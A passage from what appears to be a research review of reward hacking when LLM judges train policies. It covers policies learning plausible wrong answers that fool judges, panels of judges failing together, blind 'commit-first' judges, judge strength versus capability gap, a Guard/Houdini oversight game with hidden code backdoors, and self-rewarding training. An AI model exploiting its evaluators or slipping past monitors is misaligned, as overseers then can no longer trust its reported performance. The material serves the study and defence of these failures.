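Every judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose, so the policy had learned something that also works on judges outside its own model family. Shared origin may also have contributed, since the rates of the three Qwen judges rose most (by 20 to 26 percentage points), ahead of Gemma (15) and Llama (9). But Gemma already accepted most wrong answers, so its rate had less room to rise. As a share of the possible rise, Gemma's increase ranks second, ahead of both larger Qwen judges. The ranking therefore depends on the measure used, and with only one Gemma and one Llama judge, the comparison can't separate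 the effect of family from that of the individual model.

The result for Llama is less dramatic than it may seem. Zhou reports that the gap between Llama's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 27 percentage points to 8. Slightly more than half of that fall came from Llama accepting fewer correct answers (65% instead of 75%), and the rest came from it accepting more wrong ones. Wang also found only weak transfer to a Llama judge.

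Zhou also trained the Qwen policy directly against the unrelated Llama judge. The gap after training was still large, at 40 points, but smaller than the roughly 61 points with the policy's own judge on the same 128 questions. Much of the 40-point gap probably wasn't learned, because Llama's acceptance rates on the full test set imply a gap of about 33 points for the untrained policy.

Another replication used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three of them, approval rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, approval fell slightly and the false-positive rate didn't rise. Whether the policy learns to exploit the judge under DPO therefore depends partly on chance, at least over two rounds. Qwen3-4B then judged the Gemma answers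 from three runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in two runs where the policy had learned to exploit the Gemma judge, and fell to 31% in one where it hadn't.

The convincing Gemma answers were longer than the convincing Qwen answers, and the share that reached the length limit rose from 14% to 40% or more in the exploited runs. Judges therefore respond to something broader than whether an answer is short or long.

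### Why a panel of judges did not help

One defence is to accept an answer only if several judges from different model families all accept it. This works well if the judges' mistakes are independent. Three judges that each accept half of all wrong answers would then all accept only 12.5% of them (0.5³).

Now suppose that half of the wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge still accepts 50% overall. All three accept 0.9³ = 72.9% of the plausible answers and 0.1% of the others, so the panel accepts 36.5% of all wrong answers, nearly three times the 12.5% it would accept if the judges' errors were independent. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 72.9% of them.

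Zhou proves a general version of this for any panel that accepts an answer when all its judges approve, and in which an additional approval never turns acceptance into rejection. This includes panels that decide by unanimous or majority vote. The panel's false-positive rate cannot fall as wrong answers become more plausible, and it approaches 100% wherever every judge's rate does.

The proof assumes that all judges respond to one plausibility signal, that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as the signal rises, and that the judges' errors are independent among answers that look equally plausible. Zhou notes that any remaining positive correlation would make a unanimous panel even worse. A negative correlation would improve the panel, as would a judge whose approval depends on something other than plausibility. The conclusion that training defeats the panel also requires that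 training make wrong answers look sufficiently more plausible.

In the experiment, the panel consisted of the policy's own judge, the Llama judge and the Gemma judge, and it accepted an answer only if all three approved. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before self-play. After self-play, it accepted 55% in the run shown above and 65% on average over three runs. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 24% before self-play and 47% after. The overlap between the judges' errors therefore raised the panel's rate most before self-play, and the later increase came mainly from the higher individual rates. After self-play, the panel was hardly stricter than the Llama judge alone, which accepted 57%.

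Training against the panel itself was worse. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used to compute the reward, also went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. Since this judge comes from the same family as the policy and one of the panel members, the result doesn't show how an unrelated judge would have rated the answers.

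The panel's failure is consistent with the idea that judges share one plausibility signal, but doesn't prove it. Judges that learned the same mistakes from shared training text would also agree on wrong answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the narrower point that a panel cannot by itself correct an error that all its members accept, which is true whatever caused the error. Earlier work also found that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

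### Having the judge commit to an answer first

The remedy follows from the diagnosis. If reading an answer distorts the judgment, the judge should settle on its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. An independent judge that works this way approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

false-positive rate = judge's error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong × share of those errors that match the policy's answer

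The second factor is at most 1, so the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 minus the judge's solving accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong. Making the policy's answers more persuasive can't raise the rate above this limit, because the judge has fixed its own answer before they can persuade it.

Zhou first tried the weaker instruction to recompute the solution and reject when in doubt. On the 128-question subset, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B had to write out its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still visible in the prompt, the rate fell to 1.2%, or about one answer. Qwen3-4B's own answers were correct 97% of the time. A Llama judge that also wrote its own answer first accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

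Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, this blind judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% after it. It accepted 97% of the correct answers at both stages. Because it solved about 93% of the problems, it could have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted far fewer because only about one in six of its mistakes matched the policy's.

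The method also prevented exploitation when used as a training reward. In three new self-play runs, the blind judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers in the audits before and after training. In three runs with the Gemma policy, where Qwen3-4B solved the problems as a separate judge, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% and approval closely followed accuracy. However, accuracy did not improve.

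Zhou uses the same ceiling as a test for anchoring. With the recompute prompt, the false-positive rate exceeded the ceiling by 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. A standard inequality from information theory then implies that at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information passed from the policy's answer into the judge's own solution. But this holds only if the judge solved the problem and compared its solution with the policy's answer, as instructed. A judge that skipped the calculation would exceed the ceiling by the same amount, even though it had no solution for the policy's answer to influence.

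### How far the remedy reaches

The ordinary judge probably gave its score before doing any written work, because its output format listed the score before the explanation. It could also write at most 256 tokens, whereas the blind judge in the Gemma runs could reason and had 2,048. Part of the improvement may come from this extra room to calculate, rather than from committing to an answer before seeing the model's. A cleaner comparison would give both judges the same amount of reasoning. Lin and colleagues' judges reasoned before their verdicts and were still too generous, so anchoring is probably not just a product of the short token limit, but its size in Zhou's experiment is hard to know.

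The experiment is also an easy case for the remedy, because the policy and the judge had few errors in common. Qwen3-4B got 21% of the problems right as a policy and about 93% as a blind judge. Almost all of the policy's mistakes came from the ban on reasoning, and the judge avoided them because it could reason. If the errors came from false beliefs or missing knowledge, the judge would still make them even if it committed to its own answer before seeing the policy's.

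This may not show in the judge's overall accuracy. In the earlier example of two equally accurate judges, the independent judge gets 21 of the policy's 30 failed questions right, and the related judge gets only 6. Committing first limits the false-positive rate to at most 30% for the independent judge and 80% for the related one, but the actual rates remain 10% and 60%. Committing first removes anchoring in both cases, but the related judge would still reward most of the policy's mistakes.

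Such shared mistakes can be very common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98%. A judge that commits to an answer on such questions will often make the same error as the policy. Numerical answers can be wrong in more ways, so two wrong answers match less often. Grade-school mathematics is therefore a favourable test in this respect too.

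Lu and colleagues found that judges were lenient towards similar models even though they could write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before a verdict, which is a further reason to doubt that an answer's origin is irrelevant. More accurate models also tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers. One likely reason is that strong reasoning models check their work while solving. The Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for older Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The mistakes that remain have already passed one check by the same model, so a second check or a fresh solution will often miss them too. Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains from verification on questions of fact, where a judge needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it.

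The judge must also be able to solve the task. Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, this improved the verdicts only for judges that got more than about half of the questions right, and a judge with a wrong reference could mark a correct answer wrong. Zhou found a similar threshold in programming. When the judge committed to a solution before choosing among 16 programs, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The remedy is therefore least useful on problems the judge can't solve, where a developer without an answer key most needs a reliable judge.

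In the programming tasks, the judge had no single answer to match, because two correct programs can look entirely different. It had to decide whether the policy's program was as good as its own, so the features of a convincing answer could influence it again. That may be why a gap of 0.23 remained even for a judge that solved the tasks reasonably well. With an essay or a piece of advice, the judge has nothing to match at all. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a set of tests before reading the answer, but did not try this.

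Finally, the committed answer has to stay independent of the policy throughout training. If training also changes the model that supplies the answer, the two models can converge on a worthless answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-3B was rewarded on science questions for matching the majority of its own answers. Late in training, it gave 0 as the final answer to unrelated questions. In two examples, its working contained the correct result (68.4 grams of sucrose in one), but it still finished with 0, because all its other attempts did the same and agreement earned the full reward. A solver with frozen weights would not have changed its answers along with the policy.

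## The view that the strength of the judge decides how badly it is exploited

Committing to an answer first helped only judges that could solve most of the problems. This suggests a simpler explanation of exploitation: a weak judge accepts more wrong answers that a policy can find, regardless of where the judge came from or how it reads an answer. In the gap version of this view, the damage depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge, so a judge that is good enough for one policy may fail against a stronger one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) express this version in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In the accuracy version, the judge's own accuracy determines the damage, so a developer could keep a good judge while the policies improve.

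Weakening the judge can't show whether exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy or on the gap in strength between the policy and the judge, because it lowers the accuracy and widens the gap at the same time. Kenton and colleagues found that exploitation came sooner when they weakened their judge, which fits both versions. Keeping the same judge and changing the policy is more informative, because a stronger policy should exploit the judge more if the gap matters, but not if only the judge's accuracy does.

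### Measuring exploitation against a synthetic truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how exploitation depends on the size of a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the smaller models, and treated the gold model's scores as the true quality of the policy's answers.

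To measure how far optimization had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N sampling it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the results followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

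Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly exploitation cancels it. In best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers per question. Halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to d = 4, or about 24 million answers per question. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

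Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could optimize against them for longer before its true quality fell. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size. The researchers attribute most of β to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. That would support the accuracy version.

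Gao and colleagues also tested whether the gap in strength between policy and judge matters, by comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Against the same reward model, the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the reward model overrated both by almost the same amount. This held for a reward model with 12 million parameters and for one with 3 billion, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. The stronger policy therefore did not exploit the judge more. But they compared only two policy sizes, and they warn that their formulas may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

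### Oversight as a contest between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to detect misbehaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating for the game, as chess players do, and the ratings determine the odds:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

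Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Engels and colleagues measure a model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Below some minimum capability, all models play a game equally badly. Above it, a model's rating in the game rises in a straight line with capability until further capability no longer helps. The slope of this line can differ between the Guard and the Houdini, which determines which version of the view applies. If the slopes are equal, the outcome depends only on the gap in general capability between the two, whereas if the Houdini's line is flat, it depends only on the Guard's capability.

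The researchers found different slopes in different games. In a debate where the judge was the Guard, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. When Houdinis hid backdoors in code, they gained more from capability than the Guards did, but mostly because more of the stronger Houdinis' backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, for a general gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in the debate game, where guessing would give 50%, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. These estimates assume the best possible chain of intermediate models, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The Houdinis followed instructions to deceive and were not trained against the Guards, so the results don't show how a capability gap affects exploitation during training.

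### Two policies and eight judges

Wang tested both versions by training two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of several sizes and families. After brief training on worked solutions, the smaller policy solved 33% of held-out grade-school mathematics problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang used four judges with both policies and four more with only one, which made 12 combinations with two to four runs each. Each judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer or reasoning before its verdict. The reward came from how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

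For each combination, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. Wang again measured exploitation as the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise. For instance, the smaller policy raised the false-positive rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 16% to 47%, which is 31 of a possible 84 percentage points, or 37%. The onset of exploitation is the step at which this share first reaches a set level, either 30% or 50%, and stays at or above it for two consecutive five-step windows. The depth is the average share in steps 101–150.

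The judges' approval rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not detectably improve in any of the 12 combinations. The largest average gain on held-out problems was under 4 points, and accuracy fell with weak judges, in one case from 33% to 9%. The answers sampled during training became more accurate at first. In the four combinations Wang checked, this was mostly because the policies gave their most likely answer more often, though that answer was no more accurate than before.

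In a control experiment, Wang rewarded answers for matching the known solution. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward explains why this policy did not improve when the judge trained it. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with correct rewards.

The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, the most accurate of the eight judges, gave this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

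Wang classified 220 answers that the judges had accepted and the answer checker had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the weakest Qwen2.5 judge (10 of 40) as under the strongest (9 of 40), so the policies were not just exploiting the poor arithmetic of weak judges.

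### The judge's accuracy or the gap

Across the 12 combinations, the policies exploited more accurate judges less deeply. The rank correlation between depth of exploitation and the judge's AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. (A value of −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.) Within each family, the larger judge was also exploited less deeply.

Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, where the log-odds of p is log(p / (1 − p)). A larger gap means the judge is further ahead of the policy, so the gap version predicts slower and shallower exploitation. The correlation between the gap and the depth of exploitation was only −0.30, and its interval included zero.

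The table shows the eight combinations in which both policies trained against the same judges. The step counts are averages estimated with a statistical model, because some runs ended before reaching the threshold.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Gap | Steps to 30% | Steps to 50% | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 1.8 | 14 | 19 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.3 | 17 | 21 | 97% |
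| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 1.9 | 19 | 39 | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.4 | 34 | 46 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 2.4 | 17 | 26 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 1.0 | 23 | 37 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 2.7 | 49 | 192 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 1.5 | 45 | 90 | 41% |

Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons to test the gap version. In one, the smaller policy faced that judge with a gap of 2.4, and the larger policy faced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a gap of 1.5. The gap version predicts that the larger policy, with its smaller gap, will exploit its judge at least as quickly. Instead, the larger policy took 3.5 times as long to reach the 50% threshold, and its exploitation was half as deep. In the other comparison, the combination with the larger gap again showed faster and deeper exploitation. Both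 results contradict the idea that the gap alone determines how quickly a policy exploits its judge.

The table also lets us compare two policies more directly, under the same judge. The larger policy narrows the gap considerably, yet under three of the four judges its exploitation began later and was no deeper. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, under which the larger policy reached the 50% threshold much sooner. But this threshold is just above the level at which exploitation stopped growing, and three of the smaller policy's four runs never reached it. At the 30% threshold, the difference in timing nearly disappears. The small difference in depth also disappears after correcting for right answers that the answer checker had misread.

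But the accuracy version is not proven either. For a given policy, the gap is the log-odds of the AUC plus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can separate the explanations, and the 12 combinations of judge and policy provide too few. The intervals for the difference between the two correlations reach zero for both depth and onset. These intervals are also too narrow, because Wang treated the combinations as independent although they share judges and policies.

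The judge's AUC also depends on the policy whose answers it judges, so the two versions partly overlap. Every judge in the table had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, probably because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

Wang's experiments provide the least evidence about the case that matters most to the gap version, a judge clearly weaker than the policy. The only judge smaller than its policy was Qwen3-0.6B, which trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy 61%, so the judge was hardly weaker. Exploitation began no earlier with this judge than with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its depth was near the maximum with both.

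Studies with larger policies give mixed evidence. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical questions with judges that checked answers against a rubric. When a judge credited a policy with newly satisfying a criterion, they measured how often three stronger models all rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The GPT-4o-mini result was nearly the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, as the accuracy version predicts. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

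Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found some support for the gap version in creative writing. They used Qwen3 models throughout and treated the verdicts of a trained 32-billion-parameter judge as the truth. Under a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But under a judge that gave its verdict directly, larger policies simply reached higher quality.

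### What a judge's accuracy leaves out

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can also be a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation by the policy it trains. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of one judge during its own training and used each to train a policy. A version that agreed with the 32-billion-parameter judge 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. The judges that reasoned were more accurate than the direct ones at every size, but the policies they trained peaked lower in seven of eight matched comparisons.

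Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a sharper reversal. Their judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer was equivalent to it. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised the share of its approvals that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it approved from 49% to 62%. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge by writing a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, though the same policy never exploited the original judge.

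The original judge had a similar weakness that the policy had not found. When the researchers submitted empty symbols as answers, it accepted them 24% of the time. A test on ordinary answers can't detect this weakness, because ordinary answers are seldom just a symbol such as a brace. Larger judges were not reliably harder to trick. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12% of the trick answers on average, while a judge with half a billion parameters, trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted less than 1% in each category that Huang and colleagues highlight. They also trained a policy against a larger judge that gave verdicts in the same way, and the judge's rewards stayed close to the true ones throughout.

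These results limit the accuracy version of the view to judges of a similar type. Wang's judges were all general-purpose models with no special training in judging, and Wang restricts the conclusion to them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) sets a further limit by proving that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily better to train on. Accuracy here measures whether the reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them or how often the policy produces them.

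### The family of the judge

Among the largest judges, the policy exploited the one from its own model family least. With the 0.5B policy, Wang measured a depth of 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

Shared origin could still be harmful. The Qwen judge was also the most accurate of the three, with an AUC of 0.885 against 0.842 and 0.829, and its accuracy may have outweighed any harm from shared errors. The smaller Qwen judge, which only matched the other two in accuracy, had no such advantage in the earlier comparison. The experiment also included no Llama or OLMo policies, so it can't separate the effect of a shared family from the quality of the individual judge.

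Training with an unrelated judge can also make the policy write more like the judge. In many runs with the smaller Llama judge, the policy switched from the format it had learned for marking the final answer to "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own answers. In one run, the judge accepted wrong answers more often when they were in the new format. The policy kept the original format in all eight runs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

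Wang also tested whether Llama-3.2-3B, which was not used in those runs, would accept answers that exploited the Qwen judges. Answers learned against the weakest Qwen2.5 judge hardly transferred, measuring 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger one on the same scale as depth. The negative value means that Llama accepted the larger policy's exploiting answers less often than that policy's ordinary mistakes. Transfer was between 0.07 and 0.36 for answers learned against the two stronger Qwen judges, though some of those learned against the strongest judge were correct. A stronger judge may leave the policy only mistakes that other models also miss, but testing one outside judge is not enough to establish this.

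## The view that a model can be trained on its own judgments

A frozen judge can fall behind the policy it trains. One remedy is self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from the scores it gives its own answers. The hope is that training will improve its answering and judging at the same time.

The argument for training a model on its own judgments begins with the fact that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but confirming that 7 × 3 − 2 = 19 is quick. A model may therefore recognize correct answers that it rarely produces, and training on its verdicts would make it produce them more often.

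Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *URPO* that a frozen judge creates a "competence mismatch", because the policy keeps improving while the judge does not, and the judge's limits eventually become the policy's. When one network has both roles, what it learns from solving problems can also improve its judgments. Self-judging also needs no answer key, so it could extend training to problems that nobody has solved. The judge doesn't have to be perfect, because training tolerates random errors.

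### The original loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues made the idea well known in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring answers. They kept a scoring example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO. The trained model wrote and scored the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds and measured the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

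| | Before self-rewarding | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model improved as a judge as well as a writer, but most of its skill as a judge came from people. Without the scoring examples, it agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples raised that by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding raised it by another 3.

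The answers also more than doubled in length, and evaluators often prefer longer answers. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers agreed with GPT-4 that the model had improved. But accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell slightly during self-rewarding, from 60.3% to 57.7%. The main experiments included no run with a frozen judge, so they don't show whether the judge's improvement helped the policy. The researchers also used a different model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each round of training. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur.

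The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, which trains the model's judging directly. A third role, the meta-judge, scores the judge's verdicts, because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. But the same model plays all three roles, so nothing outside the model corrects errors the roles share.

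### One model as player and referee

URPO combines self-rewarding with outside supervision in a single GRPO run. The training data has three parts. On mathematics and coding problems, a program checks the answers. On preference data, the model scores several existing answers, and its reward is the share of answer pairs it puts in the same order as the known ranking minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A ranking of four answers with five of the six pairs right therefore earns 4/6, or 0.67. On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, scores them all and learns from those scores. Training on these prompts starts only after 100 steps on the other two parts.

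Lu, Wang and colleagues compared this method with GRPO using a separately trained reward model. They measured judging skill on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.6 | 57.2 |
| Separate reward model | 42.2 | 83.6 |
| Preferences, checked problems, open-ended prompts | 44.8 | not reported |
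| Preferences, checked problems | 31.4 | 85.2 |
| Preferences, open-ended prompts | 43.1 | 84.7 |
| Checked problems, open-ended prompts | not reported | 62.4 |

In the headline result, the joint model scored 85.15 as a judge, against 83.55 for the separate reward model. But the run that reached 85.15 had no open-ended prompts, so the model never trained on its own scores in that run. The result therefore shows that learning to solve problems can help a model learn to judge, but not that self-rewarding does. Without preference data, the judge scored only 62.4, and Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards alone cannot turn a base model into a reliable judge.

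Including the self-rewarded prompts helped the policy on open-ended requests, raising its AlpacaEval score from 31.4 to 44.8. Much of that difference arose because training without them lowered the score from the base model's 41.6. The method also depends on the starting model. Training collapsed on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and worked only on a version with extra training in reasoning. RewardBench also tests ordinary answers, not ones optimized against the judge.

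### A frozen copy as judge

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. In their method, reinforcement learning from self-reward (RLSR), the judge is a frozen copy of the policy, so it does not improve during training. On Countdown puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B judged expressions that its trained copy produced, and was given only the final expression.

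The researchers tried four wordings of the judge's instructions. With three of them, the policy learned to write false solutions that the judge accepted. With the most explicit wording, the policy improved by roughly 20%, about as much as one trained with an exact checker. But the researchers had refined the wording to reduce false positives, on a task where a program can detect every false positive. The exact checker let them tell which judge to trust, even though it didn't supply the reward for the judge-trained policies.

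The model also wrote its own practice integrals, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, rose by 8%, to 43%, and then levelled off. The exam has 20 problems, so the gain was less than two problems.

A stronger policy gained more, rising from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as the judge, although GPT-4o itself scores only 42%. A judge can therefore improve a policy that already outperforms it at the task, which supports the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Simonds and colleagues stopped the run because of cost while scores were still rising, so it doesn't show whether the policy would later have exploited the judge's errors.

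### Training the verifier alongside the policy

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek kept improving the judge, a verifier trained to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and theirs.

On a flawed proof, the verifier could still earn this reward by giving the right grade but inventing the fault. Mathematicians therefore graded its explanations too, and a meta-verifier learned from these grades to check whether the reported faults were real. When the reward included the meta-verifier's score, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof grades stayed as accurate as before.

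The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof writer. When the writer assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's grade + 0.24 × closeness of the writer's own grade × quality of its self-assessment

A writer with a worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless and nothing if it claims full marks. It earns 1 for a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment.

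In each round, the writer started from the newly trained verifier, and the next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The writer's new proofs gave the verifier harder examples. At first, people helped to label these proofs. In the last two rounds, the verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof with no confirmed faults was labelled correct. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but if every analysis missed a fault, the next verifier would have learned to accept it.

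The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's judgments. But the results come from the best of many attempts, and they don't measure how often the verifier accepted wrong proofs during training.

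*LaSeR* (2025) similarly ties a model's judgments to an outside standard, but on a smaller scale. It fits the model's scores for its own answers to the rewards from a verifier.

### Whether shared weights limit reward hacking

If policy and judge share weights, a change that helps the policy cheat may also disrupt the judge. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) state this idea as a theorem in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning tasks from English into a formal language for a planning program, the solver. The solver may accept a translation that makes the task easier, so the solver's success is only a proxy for a correct translation.

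The model had three roles, with about 95% of its parameters in common. The Actor wrote the translation, the Judge predicted whether the solver would succeed, and the Editor repaired failed translations. The theorem considers a small step of fixed length in the space of parameters and asks how much it can raise the Actor's reward beyond what better translations would explain. The relevant direction is

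g = gradient of the Actor's reward − a × gradient of correctness

where a is a positive constant. The largest possible gain is the length of g, counting only the directions in which the Actor can move. The theorem treats g as random, with the same spread σ in every direction. With separate models, the Actor can change all P of its parameters, and the expected gain grows as σ√P. With a shared network, the theorem permits only steps that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected.

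The crucial assumption is that training the Judge and the Editor constrains every direction of the shared network. Then only the Actor's own h parameters remain free, and the gain is at most of order σ√h. If k shared directions are also free, the gain grows as σ√(h + k).

In this system, h is about 1.67% of all parameters. If the assumption holds, sharing cuts the possible gain to about 13% of what it would be for a separate model of the same size, since √0.0167 ≈ 0.13. Partial constraint gives little protection, because the gain is still about 70% of that value if half of the shared directions are free.

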